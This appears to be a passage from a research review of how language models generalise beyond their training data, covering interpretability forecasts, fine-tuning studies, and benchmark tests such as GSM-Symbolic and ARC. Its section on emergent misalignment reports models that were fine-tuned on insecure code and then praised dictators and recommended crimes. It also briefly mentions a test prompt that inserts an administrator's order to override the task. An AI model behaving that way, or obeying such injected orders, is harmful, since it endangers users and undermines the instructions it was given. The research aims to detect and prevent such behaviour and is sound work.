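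Each approach has a requirement that is hard to meet for the largest language models. To predict one model's errors, Huang and colleagues needed a proposed mechanism for the task, and their tasks mostly had short answers that were easy to check. They ran counterfactual simulation on a 13-billion-parameter model only with familiar inputs, and did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation. To compare models, Li and colleagues needed dozens of similar ones whose behaviour on new data they already knew, and the largest had about 19 million parameters. A developer may have only one finished version of a large model, and Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to matter less in such models.

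Population forecasts have worked on larger networks outside language. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by a score for how well the circuit for each class of object kept its form across visual styles and stayed distinct from the circuits for other classes. This ranking correlated at 0.88 with the classifiers' accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of activation similarity. The theory behind the score assumes that models that generalise better score higher, which the researchers checked by experiment but did not prove.

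Forecasts from a model's internals are still weak for long mathematical reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the last input token was right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty as it reasoned reached 69%. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between test runs, so the probe was barely distinguishable from guessing.

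## Fine-tuning that strengthens, removes or over-extends a concept

Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour on new data depends on a concept by changing that concept during fine-tuning, then evaluating the model on data the fine-tuning did not cover. They have tried to strengthen concepts that a task needs and to remove concepts that mislead a model. Some fine-tuning also makes a model apply a concept much more broadly than anyone intended.

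### One error that should reverse every answer

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang gave people and language models a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "zir". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word, and wins $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Every 15 to 32 turns, all the correct answers swap without warning. A player who learns each word separately will get all four wrong once after a swap, but one who has worked out that there are two hidden contexts can answer the other three correctly after a single error.

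Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first new word after the error was significantly above chance. The open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed inference in 16.2% of sessions. This share rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.83. People made the inference significantly more often than the models.

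That comparison favours people, because the researchers excluded the 17 of 58 participants whose overall accuracy was below 80%. Someone who relearned every word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 turns, and score at most about 83%. The cut-off therefore probably removed many people who did not make the inference. The models only had to score above chance just before the swaps.

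### Measuring the geometry of context

Context, response and reward each have two values, giving eight conditions. Zeng and Wang used two measures to test whether a model represents context the same way across the values of response and reward.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions it has not seen. To measure it for context, the researchers trained a classifier on three of the four conditions in each of the two contexts and tested it on the remaining condition from each. They averaged the accuracy over all 16 choices of held-out conditions. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

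The parallelism score (PS) pairs each condition in one context with a condition in the other and takes the difference between their average activations. This gives four vectors, $d_1$ to $d_4$, and the score is their average cosine similarity under the best pairing:

$$\text{PS} = \max_{\text{pairings}} \; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

This extends the abstraction score $\alpha$ from two directions to four, and 1 again means that they all agree.

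Both scores were higher in sessions with inference. When the researchers trained a classifier for context on two of the words and tested it on the other two, its accuracy was 0.85 in those sessions and 0.75 in the rest. The parallelism scores were 0.50 and 0.41, respectively. The models represented the words themselves almost perfectly in both groups of sessions, so the difference was specific to context. Model size may explain part of this difference, since the researchers pooled sessions from all the models, and larger models both made the inference more often and tended to represent context better.

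A stable representation of context was not enough to produce the inference. Just before a new word appeared, CCGP for context was about 0.90 in sessions without inference, compared with 0.93 in sessions with it. Many models apparently had a usable code for context but didn't use it to choose their answers.

### Whether the geometry causes the inference

Zeng and Wang then fine-tuned the models to make the difference vectors for context, response and reward more parallel, without training them to predict any text. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training only the higher layers raised accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points, while training only the lower layers raised it by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Ordinary fine-tuning on transcripts of the game raised the share of sessions with inference more, to 76.1%, and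 also made the geometry more regular.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the training never rewarded the model for answering correctly, although it did use the correct answers. To calculate the loss, the researchers took activations from just before the model responded and grouped them by the true context, response and reward. The model could reduce this loss by learning to work out the context and the correct response, in which case the parallel directions might be a by-product.

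A better control would use the same labels to train a model to separate the eight conditions without making the directions parallel. If that model made the inference just as often, the labels would explain the improvement. The weak result in the lower layers doesn't settle this question, because those layers may come too early to compute the context.

### From insecure code to crime tips

Strengthening a concept can also make a model worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48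 questions fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

One explanation is that the model learns what kind of character it is supposed to be. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum over the characters, or personas, that the model might adopt:

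$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Suppose a model initially gives a malicious persona a probability of 1%. If that persona writes insecure code 90% of the time and an ordinary assistant does so 5% of the time, each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 18. The probability rises to 15% after one example and 77% after two. A security teacher has a good reason to write insecure code, so the same code in a lesson is much weaker evidence of malice. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but it can have a similar effect, because making the malicious persona more likely is one way to predict the training examples better.

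The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious". If the model represents malice in the same way across topics, strengthening malice for code also strengthens it for medical questions and career advice. That consistency makes an abstraction useful on new data, but here it spreads the wrong behaviour beyond code.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a representation in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few features from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test questions and steered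 the original model along each one's direction.

The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever subject they had been trained on.

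Its activity also gave an early warning of misbehaviour, rising substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still passed the behavioural tests. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Other features contributed too, including several that represented sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions in every model it examined. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment.

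Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning, by running Qwen2.5-14B on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects largely fell within one small subspace.

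Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the first subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing it also kept the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and its score for following that advice fell from 0.90 to zero. The removal may have left the model unable to write as any reckless character, rather than letting it learn the bad advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

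### Replications and objections

Other researchers have reproduced the broad misbehaviour in open models, but how often it appears depends heavily on the data and the training method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure code and got 3.4% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights fixed. Training all the weights on the same data gave 0.3%.

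Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona is an easy way to fit the data when a method can change the model only a little, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the insecure code directly. This can't be a general rule about full fine-tuning, because the effects of training on bad medical advice still spread under it, at a rate of about 19%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no broad misbehaviour, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the test questions can explain it. Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in whether they deceived, discriminated or gave dangerous instructions. If fine-tuning only strengthened or weakened a single concept of malice, these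 profiles should be more alike.

It is also unclear whether the training data have to be malicious. *Position* (2026) reports 5.88% misaligned answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on crude but harmless ones, similar to some published rates for insecure code. In Nadaf's own runs on code, the security-course version produced as much misbehaviour as the original or more (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), so the control that had supported the persona explanation failed in those runs.

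A defender of the persona explanation could reply that unusual tastes also suggest a certain kind of character. That may be true, but unless the explanation can predict in advance which harmless datasets will cause misalignment, it can fit almost any result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made some progress towards such predictions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, finding that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

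Claims that the damage is easy to undo need similar care. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from GPT-4o to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which used different data, but it shows that a superficial feature of the training examples can produce what looks like the return of a concept.

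### Removing a concept during training

If an unwanted concept helps a model fit its training data, researchers can try to make that concept unavailable. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first look for directions that might represent unwanted concepts. They find them either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the main directions in which ordinary fine-tuning changed the activations. They read texts that activate each direction strongly and choose the ones to remove. Then they fine-tune the original model again, replacing each activation vector $h$ at the chosen layers with

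$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. If $h = (3, 4)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. The projection also blocks gradients along these directions, so the model has to find another way to fit the data. After training, it runs normally, without the projection.

The table shows results that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compiled for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The last row is their own method, gradient projection. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, and a higher rate means the model learned its training task better.

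| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation does more than make the model learn less. When Casademunt and colleagues trained models on fewer insecure examples, those models were much more misaligned than ablated models that wrote equally insecure code. In Mistral-Small-24B, ablation with PCA reduced misalignment by a factor of six.

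### Cues that are always present

Casademunt and colleagues also used two tasks where a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, which also always matched the gender stereotype for the person's profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. When the researchers reversed the cue in the test data, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was often near 0%. Fine-tuning with ablation raised it to nearly 100% in some cases.

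Ablation failed on a pair of questions about subject-verb agreement and pronouns because the researchers struggled to find separate directions for these two grammatical concepts. Sparse autoencoders worked better than PCA on the tasks with misleading cues, but PCA worked better for insecure code. The method evidently depends on finding a direction that closely matches the unwanted concept, and no single way of finding one has worked best in every case.

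The training data in these tasks don't show which of the two rules is right, so the researchers supply that information when they choose which concept to remove. Their success is good evidence that the model had been relying on that concept and could learn the other rule, but someone who didn't suspect a shortcut would not know what to remove. The model can also learn another shortcut after one is removed.

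### Why removal works in some cases

A commenter in an online discussion of the method pointed out that zero is not a neutral value for activations, so setting a direction to zero may unintentionally push the model towards misalignment during training. Training would then put less pressure on the model to become misaligned itself, and the model would behave well once the direction was no longer set to zero.

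Casademunt and colleagues tested this by changing the activations and blocking the gradients separately. In one of their two models, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The same procedure can therefore work for different reasons in different models.

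Steering a model away from the misaligned persona during training can instead increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training models on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Steering in random directions did not have this effect. A plausible reason is that training compensated by strengthening the persona, which stayed stronger after the steering stopped.

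Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should remove the new link between a concept and the task but keep the concept, since the model may need it for legitimate purposes. Their method fine-tunes the model normally and finds the dominant pattern in the change to each trained weight matrix. It then restarts fine-tuning and removes that pattern from every gradient. The model can still use the concept, but training can't easily make it rely on the concept more.

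In a small model trained on bad medical advice, gradient projection cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, while a version of concept ablation cut them to 1.3%. In another test, fine-tuning a model on mostly right-leaning financial posts from Reddit raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Ablation reduced it only to 0.459, and gradient projection to 0.397.

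Nadaf also removed a persona subspace from the weight gradients, but the rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The choice of directions may explain why this result differs from that of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. They took their directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning produced, whereas Nadaf's came from activations and barely overlapped with the directions in which the weights moved.

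### Learning what a new fact implies

Fine-tuning can also spread information in ways that developers want. A model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can often infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although no training example says so. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt studied this in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, using OLMo-7B, an open language model, with 20 invented people and 20 cities. They measured how many wrong answers the model ranked above the right one, so 0 is perfect and about 9.5 is chance.

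Where the model stores the fact matters, as in the two-hop experiments. Feng and colleagues froze the early and middle layers during fine-tuning, which forced the model to store John Doe's city in later layers. The model learned the fact perfectly, with a rank of 0.00, but its average rank on the implications was 6.50. The layers that look up a city's language presumably came too early to use the new information.

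The order of the training data can determine whether a model learns to draw such conclusions. Feng and colleagues invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and gave each city an animal. If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained the model on 80 "dax" facts and the 80 "wug" conclusions that follow from them, and then taught it 20 new "dax" facts without their conclusions.

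The model could draw the new conclusions if it was trained on the original facts first or on a mix of facts and conclusions. It could not if all the conclusions came before the facts, even though it learned both equally well. A model that has already learned that John Doe "dax" Tokyo can learn to predict "tiger" by looking up that fact and converting the city into its animal, and the same steps then work for other people. If the conclusion comes first, the model has no stored fact to look up and can only memorise the answer.

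## Behavioural tests of large models on altered and new problems

Outsiders can't examine the activations of most of the largest language models, because the developers keep the weights private. But outsiders can still test these models by studying their answers to problems. They can change a familiar problem while keeping the rule that solves it, or set a problem that nobody has solved before.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

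Suppose a model answers 90% of a published set of questions correctly, but only 75% after researchers change the names and numbers. The model may have matched the original questions to similar ones from training instead of learning the rule. It may also have chosen the right calculation but made a slip in carrying it out, especially if the new numbers are larger. The new wording may be unclear, or the answer format unfamiliar. The training data may also have included the original questions, which is called contamination. In that case, 75% is the better measure of the model's ability.

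Further tests can help separate these causes. A model that writes the correct formula but gives the wrong number has failed at execution. If the errors disappear when researchers reword the instructions, the prompt probably caused them. If the model also scores about 75% on newly written questions of the same difficulty, contamination becomes more likely.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

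In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They varied the names and numbers in each template, with conditions that kept the answers sensible, to generate 50 versions of each question. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

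Adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

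Part of their evidence was that scores varied between sets of 100 questions that differed only in names and numbers. For one model, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large, because a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would typically show a gap of about 18 points.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this left a significant change in only four models. In phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote Python code and a computer ran it, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused it. They attribute the drop in only two models purely to learned patterns. With only 100 original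 questions, their analysis could have missed moderate drops, and it did not cover the effect of irrelevant details.

More recent models perform better under some of these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests for four models, the strongest of which date from 2025. The stronger models were robust to rewording, typos and changes of layout, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also performed well when irrelevant sentences were added. All four did badly when the prompt included conflicting instructions, such as a supposed administrator's order to override the task. These failures may reflect difficulty in identifying which instruction to follow more than weakness in arithmetic.

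All four models also tended to calculate an answer when the question had an impossible premise. A model can evidently apply a rule to reworded problems and still not recognise when the rule doesn't apply.

### Longer chains of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested whether models could combine many simple steps. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Neither training it on written-out steps nor continuing to train it long after its accuracy had levelled off fixed this.

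Dziri and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model matches pieces of a problem to calculations it has seen. In support of this, the model was right more often when its training data contained the same partial calculations, and it could get the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers without doing the rest of the multiplication. The other is that errors build up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, even if it follows the correct procedure throughout.

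Models from 2026 are still less accurate on long chains of steps. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, when each stage of the program works on the output of the one before. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten, and that of Kimi K3 fell from 63.8% to 38.8%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, but almost entirely because it ran out of its budget before answering.

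If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 68.8% chance of getting each stage right, it would have solved about 2% of the ten-stage problems. Its accuracy fell much less than this, perhaps partly because a mistake about a minor stage often doesn't change the overall answer.

Length can reduce accuracy even when the number of steps stays the same. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests models on questions about real-world networks described in very long inputs. Accuracy generally fell as questions got deeper. But on one task, the accuracy of the four models that could do it at all did not change consistently with depth, and it fell sharply as the relevant part of the network grew.

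Some models now carry out solutions so reliably that most of their failures must come from not finding one. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a sketch of the solution to each of 57 mathematics problems, with three attempts at each. The model completed 162 of the 171 attempts within one block of reasoning, and 168 within eight blocks.

### Writing a rule and carrying it out

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) separate these abilities more directly. They tested ten models with up to 70 billion parameters on 214 pairs of school problems. In one pair, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model receives the letters *a* to *d* for these quantities and must write the formula $(a-b-c)d$. It then applies its own formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic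 blanks, uses 53 and 89 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 53 − 89) × 17 = 3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but differed more when they used their own formulas (86.9% and 72.0%). When the researchers raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, these figures fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula for more than 85% of the problems.

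Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not mastered abstraction. However, the results with 13-digit numbers suggest that the larger models failed mainly in carrying out the calculations. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas with both the ordinary and the 13-digit numbers, but it got 181 of those problems right with the ordinary numbers and only 90 with the 13-digit ones.

In a test of recursion, in which a procedure repeatedly applies itself to its own output, the prompt described how to add two numbers one column at a time, and the models had to write down the state after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. But only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, its written steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct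 sums matched the result of its own steps. The model must usually have found the sum in some other way, so we can't treat written steps as a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

The paper also shows that a model can fail on longer problems even when a probe can read relevant information from its internal state. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on sums of up to 15 digits, using extra training signals about the numbers' structure. This raised a probe's accuracy on the last digit of the sum from 12.7% to 84.8%, but the model got only 27% of sums right with 16 or 17 digits, and 0.1% with 18 or 19.

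The researchers acknowledge several limits to these tests. They supplied the variables, so the models never had to select what to abstract from a problem. The original questions may have appeared in the training data, and nobody outside the team reviewed the new ones. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode and capped the length of answers. They add that other computational set-ups might give different results, and that tools might extend the range over which the models succeed.

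Their philosophical argument is a version of underdetermination. Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. This person's answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as proof that a model has learned a rule, but it applies equally to people, so it isn't evidence that models are worse at following rules.

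### Grid puzzles that share a concept

The school problems give the rule in words, but in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) a solver has to work out the rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, from 2023, groups such puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", but has only ten puzzles for each. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that combines a layout, a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them). For example, the solver might have to recolour everything inside a rectangle. They generated 100 puzzles per concept, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked all 1,600 by hand.

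They tested eight open reasoning models on the new and the original puzzles. An answer counted only if every cell was right.

| Model | New puzzles | Original ConceptARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 25.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 7.1% | 22.6% |
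| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 13.9% |

Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the old ones, so they suspect contamination, but that can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-27B scored 91% on the original counting puzzles and 33% on the new ones. The originals usually show the count as separate bars, whereas the new ones draw it as stripes over the input grid, and this change of format may account for much of the gap. On the new puzzles, the model also scored low on "same or different" (36%) and "order" (40%), which require comparing objects, and did best on "centre" (83%).

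Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If, for each puzzle, it had either found the rule and applied it without mistakes or failed every grid, both figures would equal its overall accuracy of about 63%. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. The actual results fall between these two cases, as we would expect if the model sometimes found the full rule and sometimes only part of it, or if it often made mistakes in applying the rule.

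More training examples can greatly improve accuracy. The researchers also trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the three examples from each puzzle, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. When retrained with 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten test grids in 58.3% of puzzles.

To see how the models represent the puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the residual stream after the third example. They measured how often a puzzle's vector was closer to the vector of a puzzle with the same label than to the vector of one with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles grouped mainly by layout. By layer 39 they grouped mainly by action, with scores of 73.4% for action, 64.5% for the benchmark's concepts, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector. The score for action was still 71.6%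 when the researchers compared only puzzles whose grids looked similar. The vectors therefore reflect operations such as recolouring or moving an object more than higher-level ideas such as "inside and outside".

This is evidence that part of the state stays similar when the scene changes, though 73% is far from a clean separation. The state may still encode the selector despite the low figure, because the method compares whole vectors and a probe could find the selector along a few directions. Mondorf and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They suggest shifting a puzzle's activations towards another group to see whether the model performs that group's operation.

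### The latest ARC-AGI scores

The strongest commercial models now do far better on related puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, lists scores on two sets of grid puzzles and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

| Model | Listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
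| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Scores on the games rose very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both earlier models. High scores on the grid puzzles don't guarantee success on the games, as the rows for GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek show.

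ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one set-up, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. This is hard to explain by blind trial and error. The model also recorded the rules of unfamiliar games in its notes, using a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize still does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

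### Mathematics with no published answer

The answer to a benchmark question may be in a model's training data. Open problems avoid this difficulty. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

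The Jacobian conjecture was that a map built from polynomials can always be undone by another polynomial map if the first map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y^2,\, y)$ has determinant 1 everywhere, and $(x-y^2,\, y)$ undoes it. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs with the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

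These results rule out the simplest form of memorisation, because no published solution existed for the models to store. They are strong evidence that models can reach correct conclusions well beyond their training examples, and they make the broad conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew in 2024 untenable for the best current systems. They do not show how new the individual steps were. A proof may combine known techniques in a way nobody had tried, which would be impressive compositional generalisation, or it may need an idea with no close precedent. Mathematicians can investigate this by comparing the proof with earlier work.

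The text of a proof can't show what happened inside the network, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The network might have general internal states for mathematical objects, or a vast number of narrower rules that together cover what the proof needs, as Othello-GPT's local rules cover nearly every position on its board. Qwen3-32B's sums show that even in simple arithmetic, a model's correct output may not match its visible working.

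### Written reasoning, search and tools

A high score depends on the whole system, including the software around the network as well as its weights. Written reasoning can help, as with two-hop questions, but how much of it the model can still use later also matters. In one comparison on ARC-AGI-3, access to earlier work made more difference than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same effort and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

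Tools can carry out a rule for a model. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave models the first few terms of a hidden formula and asked for the next one. To find the next term, a model had to cancel the effect of all the known terms. Without tools, models succeeded less often as the number of known terms grew, until their performance collapsed. This collapse did not occur when they could write and run code. Similarly, a calculator would probably have let Llama-3.1-70B solve many of the 13-digit problems that it got wrong despite writing the right formula.

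When a model can use tools, the abstraction itself may end up outside the network. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra could run code while playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, another to model the patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. Such a program can apply a rule unchanged for thousands of moves. The network still has to work out the rule and write it down correctly, but it doesn't have to keep the rule stable in its activations over a long calculation.

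Search also helps because a model that makes many attempts needs to succeed only occasionally. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and correct solutions can be reliably recognised, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. Even without repeated attempts, a low success rate can yield many results when there are enough problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Benchmark scores include every failure, so the same kind of system can settle a famous conjecture and still lose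 marks for mistakes on a ten-stage program.
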